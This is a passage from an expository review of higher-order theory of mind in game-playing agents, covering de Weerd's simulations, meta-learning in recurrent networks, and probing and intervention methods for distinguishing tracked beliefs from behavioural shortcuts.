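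(1 − c) × old probability + c

and she multiplies the probabilities of the other moves by 1 − c. If her zero-order beliefs are 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, and first-order reasoning predicts paper with a confidence of 0.9, she arrives at 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors. She therefore plays scissors, whereas her zero-order beliefs alone would have made her play paper.

After each round, Ann checks the predictions and updates her confidence in each order, using a learning speed λ that is also between 0 and 1. Her confidence c becomes (1 − λ) × c + λ if the order was right and (1 − λ) × c if it was wrong. With λ at 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 or falls to 0.36. But if first-order reasoning has already made the correct prediction, Ann's confidence in second-order reasoning does not increase. All confidences start at zero, so every agent first plays like a zero-order agent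 and moves to a higher order only when lower orders predict wrongly.

The learning speed λ also determines how quickly an agent forgets. An agent with λ = 1 expects its opponent to repeat the last move, while an agent with λ = 0 never updates its beliefs. Ann assumes that her opponent learns at the same speed as she does, which is usually false.

### Where the advantage runs out

De Weerd and colleagues had each agent play an opponent one order lower, and varied both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, they averaged the scores over 500 matches of 20 games for each combination of speeds. An agent that plays at random has an expected score of zero against any opponent, so theory of mind can help only against opponents whose play has some regularity.

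Three other games tested how far the result depended on the rules. "Elemental" rock-paper-scissors has five actions, each of which loses to one other. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock also has five, but each loses to two others. In Limited Bidding, both players hold tokens worth 1 to 5 and reveal one per round, and the higher token wins. Players can use each token only once, so they have to plan ahead.

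| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Elemental version | Lizard-Spock version | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | wins by slightly less | usually wins, by less | wins if its speed is above 0.08 |
| 2 against 1 | wins by slightly less | wins | sure to win on average only if its speed is above 0.7 | wins if its speed is above 0.12 |
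| 3 against 2 | small advantage, with some losses | small advantage | does well only against slow learners | barely ahead |
| 4 against 3 | the faster learner wins | the faster learner wins | mostly the faster learner wins | no advantage |

The first two orders give a clear advantage, the third a small one and the fourth almost none. The third order added little even in the elemental version, which allows five predictions. Rock-paper-scissors allows only three, and in the example above third-order Ann makes the same prediction as zero-order Ann, but this doesn't seem to be the only reason the third order helps so little.

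De Weerd and colleagues attribute the limit to the second-order opponent's behaviour. Both players start at zero order, move to first order when they notice that first-order predictions work, and later move to second order for the same reason. The second-order opponent then has no model that fits a player of its own order, so all its predictions fail, it loses confidence in them, and it falls back towards zero-order play. When the third-order agent drops to first-order play to exploit this, the opponent recognises what it is doing and moves back up, so the third-order agent has to keep adapting to a changing strategy.

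On this explanation, the third order doesn't help because of how these particular opponents react when they are confused. Other designs give other limits, so there is no general law that returns disappear after the second order. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) describes an evolutionary simulation by Devaine and others with similar agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a competitive game of hide-and-seek, only the agents with the highest order survived. In a coordination game, the population settled at two thirds second-order and one third first-order agents. Franke and Galeazzi used randomly generated games and found that each level kept its advantage over the one below, although zero-level agents could sometimes invade a population of only deep reasoners.

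Theory of mind is less useful in the lizard-Spock version because it is harder to predict an opponent's move from his beliefs. If Ann's opponent expects her to play paper, he can answer with scissors or lizard, and she can't tell which even if she knows what he expects. *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, describes a 2012 version of the simulation in which agents chose their moves with some randomness. A first-order agent's best average score against a zero-order one, where 1 would mean winning every time, fell from 0.9 in the ordinary game to 0.3 in the lizard-Spock version.

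For the same reason, first-order agents did best against opponents that learned quickly. A zero-order opponent who learns quickly responds to Ann's last move, which she remembers as well as he does. One who learns slowly may have almost no preference between the three moves, so a tiny difference between his beliefs and the ones she attributes to him can make her prediction wrong.

### A comparison with people

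People who play such games repeatedly may use more than the one or two steps of reasoning that economists usually find. In the Mod game, each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 24 and wins a point for every other player who picked the number one lower, with 1 beating 24. In equilibrium, players choose at random, but Frey and Goldstone, who introduced the game, found that people move around this circle of numbers in a pattern. They most often choose a number zero to four above their previous choice, and tend to keep the step the same size from round to round.

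In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated groups of five agents of the same order over 100 rounds and compared them with these records. Zero-order agents nearly always moved up by one. First-order agents moved up by one or two but, unlike people, kept switching between the two. Second-order agents moved up by as many as three and third-order agents by as many as four, and both tended to keep the same step size, as people do.

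They conclude that people may reason at second order or higher when they have many rounds to learn. The evidence is indirect, because the people never played against the agents and the comparison is between the overall shapes of histograms. Someone who had noticed that the winning number tends to rise by two or three each round could produce the same pattern without attributing a belief to anyone.

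### Agreeing on a code

A higher order can also help agents that share a goal, but it sometimes makes them do worse. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender and a receiver who each have a token in the centre of a three-by-three grid. Each token has to end up on its own target square, but only the sender knows the targets. The sender moves first and can tell the receiver where to go only through the path its token takes. Afterwards both learn only whether they succeeded.

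Two zero-order agents can take a long time to agree on what a message means. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left, and the receiver wrongly goes to the square on the right. The agents then draw reasonable but contradictory conclusions from the failure. The sender concludes that this path makes the receiver go right, while the receiver concludes that it means anywhere but right.

De Weerd and colleagues counted how many times a pair failed before it had succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. In one setting, senders preferred the shortest message they expected to work. In the other, they also preferred paths that passed through the receiver's target, as human senders do.

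| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures, short paths preferred | Failures, short paths through the target preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

A single first-order receiver cuts the failures from 771 to 49. It considers what a sender would have meant by a path and, after a failure, what the sender will now expect that path to achieve. This resolves the misunderstanding described above.

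Giving the sender a first-order model as well raises the failures from 49 to 139, because each agent now wrongly expects a zero-order partner. In this design, the best reply to a partner who reasons at a given order is to reason exactly one order higher, so partners whose orders do not fit this pattern can coordinate worse. A second-order receiver with a zero-order sender fails 290 times for the same reason. A first-order sender with a zero-order receiver still fails 221 times, even though the sender is exactly one order higher, because the receiver does not reason about what the sender meant.

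Second-order reasoning made a real difference only in the second setting. Suppose the sender has to finish in the top left corner and the receiver's target is the top right corner. If the sender moves right, up, left and left, its token passes through the middle right square, the top right corner and the top middle square. A first-order receiver rules out the top middle, because the sender could have gone there by a shorter path, but it cannot choose between the other two. A second-order sender predicts this and moves up, right, left and left instead. The only detour on this path is to the top right corner, so the receiver identifies the target the first time.

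This worked because the receiver knew which paths the sender would find natural. Without the shared preference for paths through the target, the second-order sender with a first-order receiver failed 52 times, slightly more than a zero-order sender with the same receiver, but with the preference it never failed. Two second-order agents never failed either, so equal orders are not always a handicap. A second-order agent can also fall back on a lower order.

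### Negotiation

Most bargaining involves both conflict and common interest. In the game Colored Trails, players cross a board of coloured tiles by handing in a chip of the matching colour for each step, and can trade chips to get closer to their goals. Two players who need different colours can both gain from a trade, but each also wants to keep as many spare chips as possible.

In the 2015 study, de Weerd and colleagues had two agents exchange offers until they agreed or one withdrew. Neither knew the other's goal, and no two negotiations used the same board. First-order theory of mind was of limited use, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal, whereas each additional order usually helps less than the one before.

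The reason is that an offer also gives information. If Ann asks for two red chips, her partner can infer that she wants to reach a place that red tiles lead to. A first-order Ann can make such inferences about her partner, but a second-order Ann can also consider what her offers lead him to believe about her goal, and choose offers that help him propose a trade she wants. This is second-order in the strict sense, because she is reasoning about his belief about her goal. People who negotiated with the agents also used second-order theory of mind without prompting if the agent was capable of it too.

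In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij later studied how much the setting matters. Two agents made simultaneous offers to a third, who accepted the better one or neither. All three could see the board, the chips and everyone's goals. The researchers compared an environment where the board, chips and goals stayed the same in every game with one where only the goals changed and one where everything changed.

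Theory of mind was of little benefit when the environment was highly predictable, because a zero-order agent could learn from experience which offers the third player accepted, and that knowledge stayed accurate. In the more changeable environments, past offers were less useful for predicting the next game, and agents with theory of mind scored higher. They could look at a new board, put themselves in another player's place and work out what that player would want. The zero-order agents saw the same board and the same goals but had no way to use this information in a situation they had not met before.

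### What made each order pay

Robalino and Robson (2016) made a similar argument about evolution in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*. When individuals keep meeting new situations, those who learn what others prefer have an advantage over those who learn how to act in each situation separately, because knowledge of preferences carries over. The advantage grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. If a game has four endings and each can be any of 20 outcomes, there are 160,000 different games, but a player only needs to learn the other player's preferences over 190 pairs of outcomes. This argument supports first-order theory of mind, since a preference is a single mental state, but it does not explain why anyone would need the second order.

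Theory of mind helps when another agent's behaviour changes from one situation to the next but still follows from what that agent wants and believes. In the changing negotiations, players were hard to predict from their past behaviour but easy to predict from their goals and the current board. The lizard-Spock game was unpredictable in a different way, and theory of mind was less useful there because even a correct view of the opponent's beliefs left two moves equally likely.

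Where behaviour does not change in this way, memory may help more than theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues report from additional experiments that an agent in rock-paper-scissors seems to gain more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from representing the opponent's mind. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind offered benefits beyond those of memory. A recurrent network already has memory, so a comparison with agents that remember little will overstate what the network would gain from theory of mind.

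To be useful, second-order theory of mind requires both novelty and another agent whose behaviour depends on what it thinks the second-order agent believes or wants. In the competitive games, this was an opponent with first-order theory of mind. In the coordination game, it was a receiver who tried to work out what the sender meant, and in the two-player negotiation, it was a partner who could learn about the agent's goal from its offers. A second-order agent did about as well as a first-order one against a zero-order opponent in rock-paper-scissors.

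Third-order reasoning would in turn help only with partners who have a stable second-order model, and the opponents in the competitive games abandoned theirs as soon as it failed. Negotiation may again be an exception, since de Weerd and colleagues mention simulations in which even fourth-order reasoning may have helped. In all of these studies, however, the researchers built the orders into the agents, which only had to choose which one to use. An agent that had to learn each order would get no reward for learning the second until it met others who already used the first.

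## What would memory and environment have to provide for a recurrent network to learn nested beliefs?

To learn what its partners believe about it, a recurrent network needs a memory that can hold those beliefs and training that rewards it for using them. The memory requirement is easier to meet. Researchers in meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones, have explained how reward can turn plain memory into something close to a probabilistic belief.

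### From memory to inference

The explanation comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Before each episode, the trainer resets the network's memory and draws a task at random, without telling the network which one. For an agent that plays with others, the hidden task can be a partner drawn from a population.

Suppose half of the partners show heads 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. After seeing one heads, the network cannot be sure which kind of partner it has. But 80% of the training episodes that begin with heads involve a partner of the first kind, so the next coin is heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A network that minimises its prediction error will learn to answer 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

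P(next | history) = Σ P(next | partner, history) × P(partner | history)

The training episodes already contain each kind of partner in the right proportions, so the network does not have to calculate this sum. Training stores the results in the weights ahead of time. Ortega and colleagues, and later *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), describe this as amortised Bayesian inference.

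During an episode, the hidden state has to hold a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for prediction. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. After n tosses, the probability that the next is heads is (heads + 1) / (n + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and found that its memory states, when plotted, formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

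Learning to act is harder than learning to predict, because training has to find the best policy, which isn't known in advance. If training succeeds, the network acts as a Bayesian planner would, sometimes giving up immediate reward to find out what kind of partner it has.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four "bandit" tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The tasks were simple enough to calculate the optimal behaviour, and the trained LSTMs' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from it. The researchers also tried to translate the network's internal states into those of an ideal Bayesian agent, and the reverse. The ideal agent could reproduce the network's computations well, but the network could not always reproduce the ideal agent's. The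 researchers suspect that the network keeps more information than it needs. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although both contain two heads and one tails, since training does not reward it for discarding the difference.

In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that matched the ideal agent's fairly well. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large random recurrent network ends up in a different state after almost every history. An untrained network may therefore already hold the information it needs to work out a partner's beliefs, but training would still have to teach it to use that information.

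None of these 14 tasks included another agent, and the theory applies only to networks that reach the optimum. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to reach the optimum, or training may not converge to it. The population of training partners also limits what the network can infer, just as a list of hypotheses limits a Bayesian agent. Training only with partners that have fixed habits does not reward a network for tracking whether a partner is forming beliefs about it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent can predict others accurately only if it allows for the beliefs they form about it, but this is true only when the others form such beliefs.

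### One number for an opponent's belief

The game of matching pennies can illustrate what happens when they do. Ann, the learner, and Bob, her opponent, each show a coin. Bob wins if the coins match and Ann wins if they differ. Bob keeps an estimate x of the probability that Ann will show heads, and updates it after every round:

x becomes 0.7x + 0.3 if Ann showed heads, and 0.7x if she showed tails

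Bob shows heads if x is above 0.5 and tails if it is below, and picks at random if it is exactly 0.5. If x starts at 0.5 and Ann shows heads, heads and then tails, x moves to 0.65, 0.755 and then 0.5285. Bob will therefore show heads next, and Ann can win by showing tails.

A recurrent network could easily keep track of x. If a GRU's gate stays at 0.3 and the candidate value is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, one entry of the hidden state takes the same values as Bob's estimate. The only input the network needs is its own last move. By using this number to choose her moves, Ann wins every round after the first, whereas a player who ignores the past can win no more than half.

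This would be only a first-order model of how Bob sees Ann, because x is his estimate of her next move. Ann may not even need this model to win. When she shows tails at x = 0.65, she wins, and x falls to 0.455. Bob now shows tails, so she wins with heads, and x rises to 0.6185. Each winning move pushes x back across 0.5, so her winning moves alternate between heads and tails. A network that had learned only to alternate would win just as often, without any record of Bob's belief.

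### Making the opponent harder to read

Suppose now that Ann meets some Bobs who learn quickly, as above, and some who learn slowly, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.7 and 0.3. If Ann shows heads three times and then tails twice, the fast Bob's estimate is 0.41 and the slow Bob's is 0.51, so they show different coins. To track their beliefs, Ann would have to work out which Bob she was facing. But she can still beat both by switching every round, and both behave identically when she does. This variation alone therefore gives her no reason to learn how fast Bob learns, and no evidence about it.

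The shortcut fails if Bob sometimes misses a move, which leaves his estimate unchanged. Ann can't see when this happens, so she can no longer calculate his belief from her own moves. Suppose she has been switching for a long time against the slow Bob, whose estimate now moves between 0.474 and 0.526, and he misses a tails. The table shows the next seven rounds for two versions of Ann, assuming he misses nothing else. One keeps switching, while the other knows his learning rate and works out from her first loss that he missed a move.

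| Round | Bob's estimate | Switching Ann | Result | Bob's estimate | Tracking Ann | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | heads | loses | 0.526 | heads | loses |
| 2 | 0.574 | tails | wins | 0.574 | tails | wins |
| 3 | 0.516 | heads | loses | 0.516 | tails | wins |
| 4 | 0.565 | tails | wins | 0.465 | heads | wins |
| 5 | 0.508 | heads | loses | 0.518 | tails | wins |
| 6 | 0.557 | tails | wins | 0.466 | heads | wins |
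| 7 | 0.502 | heads | loses | 0.520 | tails | wins |

Against the slow Bob, one missed move makes the switching Ann lose four rounds and the tracking Ann lose one. Against the fast Bob, either would lose only one, because his estimate crosses back over 0.5 sooner. In round 3, Ann should play tails against the slow Bob and heads against the fast one, although she has seen the same things since the missed move in both cases. She therefore has to infer his learning rate from how he responded to earlier slips.

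If Bob often misses moves, several values of x may fit what Ann has seen. She would then do best to keep a probability for each combination of learning rate and estimate, as an agent in an interactive POMDP would. A simpler rule, such as "after a loss, show the winning coin twice if this Bob seems slow", might do nearly as well. But she would need more such rules the more the Bobs differ.

### What the environment has to provide

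The game suggests five conditions that an environment has to meet before reward favours tracking a partner's beliefs about the agent.

| Condition | How the game meets it | What the network could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Partners form beliefs about the agent and act on them | Bob chooses his coin according to x | learn how often each partner shows heads |
| Those beliefs vary in ways the agent cannot know in advance | Bobs learn at different rates and miss different moves | follow one routine stored in its weights |
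| Reward depends on the difference | the winning coin changes when x crosses 0.5 | ignore what partners expect |
| The history contains evidence about the beliefs | Ann sees both players' coins | use the policy that works best on average |
| No shorter summary earns as much | switching keeps losing after a missed move | learn the shorter summary |

Experiments have varied some of these conditions. Mon-Williams and colleagues found the clearest representations of partners' abilities when partners varied and the network could influence what they did. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents stopped cooperating if they trained without a varied pool of opponents or were told whom they were facing. Neither study tested all five conditions. Ortega and colleagues call it an open challenge to identify what property a class of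 tasks must have for a network to learn a given capability, and they know of no adequate formal language for the question. The five conditions would make tracking worthwhile, but they do not guarantee that a network will learn it.

The fifth condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a designer can check the other four by looking at the environment but can confirm the fifth only by ruling out every shorter summary.

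Second-order theory of mind requires a stronger version of the first condition, in which the agent's partners form beliefs about its knowledge or goals. Suppose Bob puts a coin under a cup, and Ann wins if she plays the opposite of what it shows. Ann sometimes gets to peek. If Bob thinks she has seen the coin, he turns it over before she plays; otherwise he leaves it. If Ann has seen heads, she should play heads when Bob thinks she knows, because he will have turned the coin to tails, and play tails when he thinks she doesn't. Her reward therefore depends on what Bob believes about her knowledge. But if Bob can only find out that she peeked by watching her, she needs to remember only whether he was facing her when she did.

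### Why the nesting may never need representing

More generally, a partner's mind matters to an agent mostly because it affects what the partner will do. If two descriptions of that mind predict the same behaviour in every circumstance, the agent can treat them as the same.

Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) used this idea, behavioural equivalence, to simplify interactive POMDPs. There are infinitely many possible models of another agent, because beliefs vary continuously and may contain further beliefs. Grouping the models that lead to the same behaviour made the problem finite, so they could calculate a complete optimal solution, which they illustrated with the tiger game. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, point out that an agent can keep a single model from each group without any loss, since only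 the other agent's predicted behaviour affects its plans.

The groups can mix different orders of theory of mind. Bob might show heads because he expects Ann to show heads, because he thinks she expects tails from him and will therefore show heads, or because he tends to copy the coins she has shown recently, without holding any beliefs. If these three explanations predict the same coin after every possible sequence of moves, Ann cannot earn more by telling them apart.

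*Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) measured how far such grouping can go in a simulated classroom. A bully decides whether to pick on another child in front of an onlooker whose approval he wants, and has to predict how the teacher will punish them. The teacher chooses among 2,401 punishment policies, considering how the bully will respond to each. The bully starts with 66 possible models of the teacher, which differ in how much she cares about each of the three children. Pynadath and Marsella repeated the simulation for 66 types of bully with different motives. Each type needed to distinguish only four or five models, because the others led the teacher to the same policies as these. Across all combinations of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only eight different policies.

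They then also merged models that predicted different behaviour if confusing them would not reduce the bully's expected utility. For instance, a bully who is sure that the onlooker will laugh anyway has no reason to care whether the teacher would punish the onlooker. This left two to four models. Seven types of bully could stop modelling the teacher altogether and lose at most 10% of their expected utility, but 14 types could not, even if a 100% loss was acceptable. These numbers are specific to one small example. The models of the teacher differed only in her preferences, and the bully assumed that she understood him correctly, so the study did not test whether models in which she has false beliefs about him could be merged in the same way.

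The argument removes less for recurrent networks than it might seem. Two models of Bob are equivalent only if they predict the same behaviour for the rest of the game. With one round left, it matters only whether his estimate is above or below 0.5, so the fast Bob's possible estimates form two groups. With two rounds left there are four groups, because an estimate of 0.55 would fall below 0.5 after one tails but 0.9 would not. There are six groups with three rounds left and ten with four. Zeng and Doshi also tried grouping models only by the next action they predict, which leaves fewer groups. But models in the same group can then end up in different groups after the same observation, so this method is in general only an approximation.

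Over a long game, then, Ann may still need a memory that tracks x quite closely, but she doesn't need anything that marks x as a belief, or as a belief about her. A network trained on reward might preserve these distinctions anyway, since nothing forces it to discard spare information, but doing so would not increase its reward.

One exception is when reward depends directly on what the partner thinks. Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a teacher who would rather be liked than feared, even if her students obey her equally either way. For such an agent, two models that predict the same behaviour can differ in value.

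The other exception is new situations, where models that gave the same answers throughout training may give different ones. In the game with the cup, remembering whether Bob was facing Ann works only if facing her is the only way he can find out. Suppose he could also hear the cup move, see her in a mirror or learn of it from Carol, and that his belief affected whether he turned the coin, how much he bet and whether he agreed to another game. With ten kinds of evidence and ten kinds of decision, a network that learned each pairing separately would have to learn 100 connections. A network that combined all the evidence into a single record of whether Bob thinks Ann knows, and used that record for every decision, would have to learn only 20. It could also respond correctly to pairings that were not in its training.

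An environment that keeps producing new combinations would therefore put much more pressure on a network to represent what its partner thinks it knows. A network with enough memory and training could still learn the 100 connections one by one, and would get the same reward until it encountered a new combination.

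## How can a nested belief be told apart from a shortcut?

A network that tracks what its partner believes can earn the same reward as one that has learned a simpler routine. To tell the two apart, researchers can measure a network's success at the task, pair it with new partners, read its hidden state with a probe, or change that state and observe the effect. Each of these tests can mislead when used alone.

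### Success and transfer

Wagner and colleagues point out that a right answer is evidence of theory of mind only if the task requires theory of mind. Even then, an accidental regularity may have revealed the answer. Written tests for language models can contain such regularities, and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) proposes asking an advanced model to look for them, which catches about 80% of the simple ones. In matching pennies, the shortcut is to alternate heads and tails, so even a perfect score does not show that Ann tracks Bob's belief.

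Pairing an agent with new partners is a harder test. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents together to cover three landmarks without colliding. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes. They then paired it with two partners that each always went to a fixed landmark. The team covered all three landmarks 78% of the time when the partners left landmark 3 free, but only 5% of the time when they left landmark 1 free and 2% when they left landmark 2 free. The agent favoured landmark 3 and did not adjust to where the others were going. Shuffling the agents' order in every training episode, so that none could rely on fixed habits in the others, largely removed the problem.

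Success with new partners is weaker evidence of a nested belief than failure is of a shortcut. Ann could move from the fast-learning Bob to the slow one without losing just by alternating, which is a shortcut. Testing her with new partners is informative only if the shortcut fails with them, so the experimenter has to guess what the shortcut is.

### Forcing an unusual opening

Another way to make a shortcut fail is to choose the network's moves for a few rounds. For example, the experimenter could make Ann show heads four times against the fast Bob, who shows heads whenever his estimate x is above 0.5. This raises x from 0.5 to about 0.88. Ann then chooses freely again.

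| Free round | Bob's estimate | Tracking Ann | Result | Bob's estimate | Alternating Ann | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | tails | wins | 0.880 | tails | wins |
| 2 | 0.616 | tails | wins | 0.616 | heads | loses |
| 3 | 0.431 | heads | wins | 0.731 | tails | wins |
| 4 | 0.602 | tails | wins | 0.512 | heads | loses |

The alternating Ann wins every round after the fourth, because her switching has brought x back close to 0.5. She would win 98 of 100 free rounds, so the experimenter has to look at the individual moves, not the total score.

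This opening rules out alternation, but not other rules such as "After three or more of the same coin, show the other one twice", which produces the same moves as tracking. That rule fails against the slow Bob, because Ann needs to show tails three times after four forced heads and five times after ten. The order of the forced moves also matters. With the fast Bob, heads-heads-tails-tails leaves x at 0.37 and tails-tails-heads-heads leaves it at 0.63. A tracker would respond to these two openings with different coins, while a network that only counted heads would treat them alike. The more varied the openings, the closer a rule has to come to calculating x to produce the right moves in all of them.

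Failure is harder to interpret. In ordinary winning play, x soon moves only between about 0.41 and 0.59. A network that tracked x accurately within that range might still fail at 0.88 because it had never learned what to do there.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity out of an already trained network's hidden state. Matiisen and colleagues used one on the agents from the shuffled training. It predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. These networks had no memory, so the information must have come from the current observation. But a probe on the observation itself was less accurate, which suggests that the network had made the information easier to read out.

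A probe can show how accessible some information is, but not that the network has added any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this point about language models, whose representations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that the definition of what researchers are looking for should include a comparison with what a probe can reconstruct from the input.

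*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further problems with probes. They can extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights, complex probes can memorise their training examples, and probes can find properties that are useless for the network's task. A similar problem may have affected the cooking experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues. Their probes became better at reading a partner's speed as the episode went on even when the agent could not influence the partner, although they did much better when it could.

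These problems are worse when the quantity is another agent's view of oneself, because that view is often a function of one's own past actions. If a is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, Bob's estimate after a long game is

x = 0.3 × (a₁ + 0.7a₂ + 0.49a₃ + …)

where a₁ is Ann's latest move, a₂ the one before, and so on. This is a weighted sum, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. From a memory that merely stored Ann's last ten moves, a probe could recover x to within 0.015.

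The alternating Ann needs even less memory. In steady play, x is about 0.59 after she shows heads and 0.41 after she shows tails, so a probe could read Bob's estimate almost perfectly from a network that stores only its last move. The same probe would go wrong after the forced opening, when x is 0.88. Reading only whether Bob expects heads or tails is even easier, because a winning network is about to show the opposite coin and the probe can pick up that decision instead.

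Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to subtract what a baseline already explains. They train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden state h, and compare how well the two perform:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros only fill the space that the hidden state h would occupy. Suppose B is the record of Ann's moves, and a probe correctly predicts Bob's next coin 80% of the time from B, 75% from h and 90% from both. Adding h to B raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, which comparing B alone with h alone would not show.

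If Bob never misses a move, Ann's moves determine x, and the gain will be close to zero whatever the network has learned. The measure becomes useful when Bob sometimes misses a move, because his estimate then depends on something that Ann can only infer from his coins. A careful experimenter would also add those coins and Ann's next move to the baseline. Any remaining gain would come from computation that the network has done and a simple probe could not do.

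### Changing the hidden state

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state can contain leftover information that later steps never access. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but replacing the contents of those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the contents of the corresponding parts changed the answer, even though probes could read little from them.

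Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information that probes find in it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) intervened on a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a single-player puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They first trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These did far better than probes on the raw board. Then they built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the vectors the probes had learned to the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the one to take. The agent took the long route in 56–99% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of level. Random vectors of similar size had this effect in only 4–34% of cases.

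The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) describes a small, single-researcher attempt to extend the method to two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and have to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors, with a penalty if they collide. Each can watch the other move but does not know the other's goal. Cao used a probe to predict from one agent's memory which corridor its partner would take. The probe's F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, rose from 0.344 at the start, no better than chance, to 0.903 by step five.

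Cao then added the probe's direction for a particular corridor to the agent's memory during play. The probabilities of the agent's next actions shifted slightly, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. Cao prefers a geometric explanation, in which the direction that best predicts the partner's choice may not be the one the policy uses. But the agent may also not have used the information at all. By step five, the partner may already have been visibly heading for a corridor, and Cao does not report a probe on the raw observations that could rule this out.

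The two agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao acknowledges as a serious confound. An agent whose partner runs on the same network may predict the partner only because it would do the same thing itself. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022) reports that agents in a competitive game do use what they know about their opponents, so the failed intervention does not show that agents in general ignore such knowledge.

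An intervention also has to change behaviour in the right way. When Cao injected a direction for "dish" into an agent playing the cooking game Overcooked, the team's score fell by 20 points, but it was unclear what the agent now perceived. Random damage to its memory might also have lowered the score.

Matching pennies allows a much more specific prediction. After the four forced heads, x is 0.88 and a tracker will show tails twice. If the experimenter changes the network's record of x to 0.616, the tracker should still show tails first, because Bob would show heads at either value. It should then switch to heads one round too early and lose that round. An edit that merely pushed the network towards heads would change its first move as well.

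### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Animal researchers have argued about a similar problem since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In the best-known experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for two pieces of food. Both chimpanzees can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other. The subordinate strongly prefers the piece its rival can't see, so it seems to consider what its rival can see.

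Sceptics reply that an animal that seems to attribute knowledge to others may only be reading their behaviour. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* explains that an animal might follow a rule such as "she will approach the food if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it", without attributing any knowledge to her. Animals cannot observe other minds directly, so whatever they attribute must rest on cues like these, and a sceptic can always propose a rule that links the cues directly to the response.

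Defenders answer that such rules become implausible as the evidence accumulates. A single ability to tell what others see would explain many results that might otherwise each need a separate rule. *Vicarious representation* reports that other researchers repeated the food experiment with better controls and got the same result. *The Social Brain Is Not Enough* quotes Call and Tomasello, who concluded that chimpanzees clearly do more than learn "mindless behavioral rules", though they probably do not understand false beliefs.

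The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test to separate the two views, in which an animal must apply its own experience of seeing to someone else. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* reports that ravens did this with peepholes, protecting their food from a competitor they could not see. It concludes that this is strong evidence against the sceptics, though the ravens did not allow for the limited view from each peephole. Dogs failed a comparable test with unfamiliar barriers. The dispute continues, and Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, found little consensus after some 40 years of research.

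Experimenters can control everything a network encounters in training, which is impossible with animals, so they know which rules it had a chance to learn. Heyes's test would be easy to adapt. A network could stand behind a new kind of screen and learn that the screen blocks its view, without ever meeting a partner behind one. The experimenter could then check whether the network treats a partner behind the screen as ignorant.

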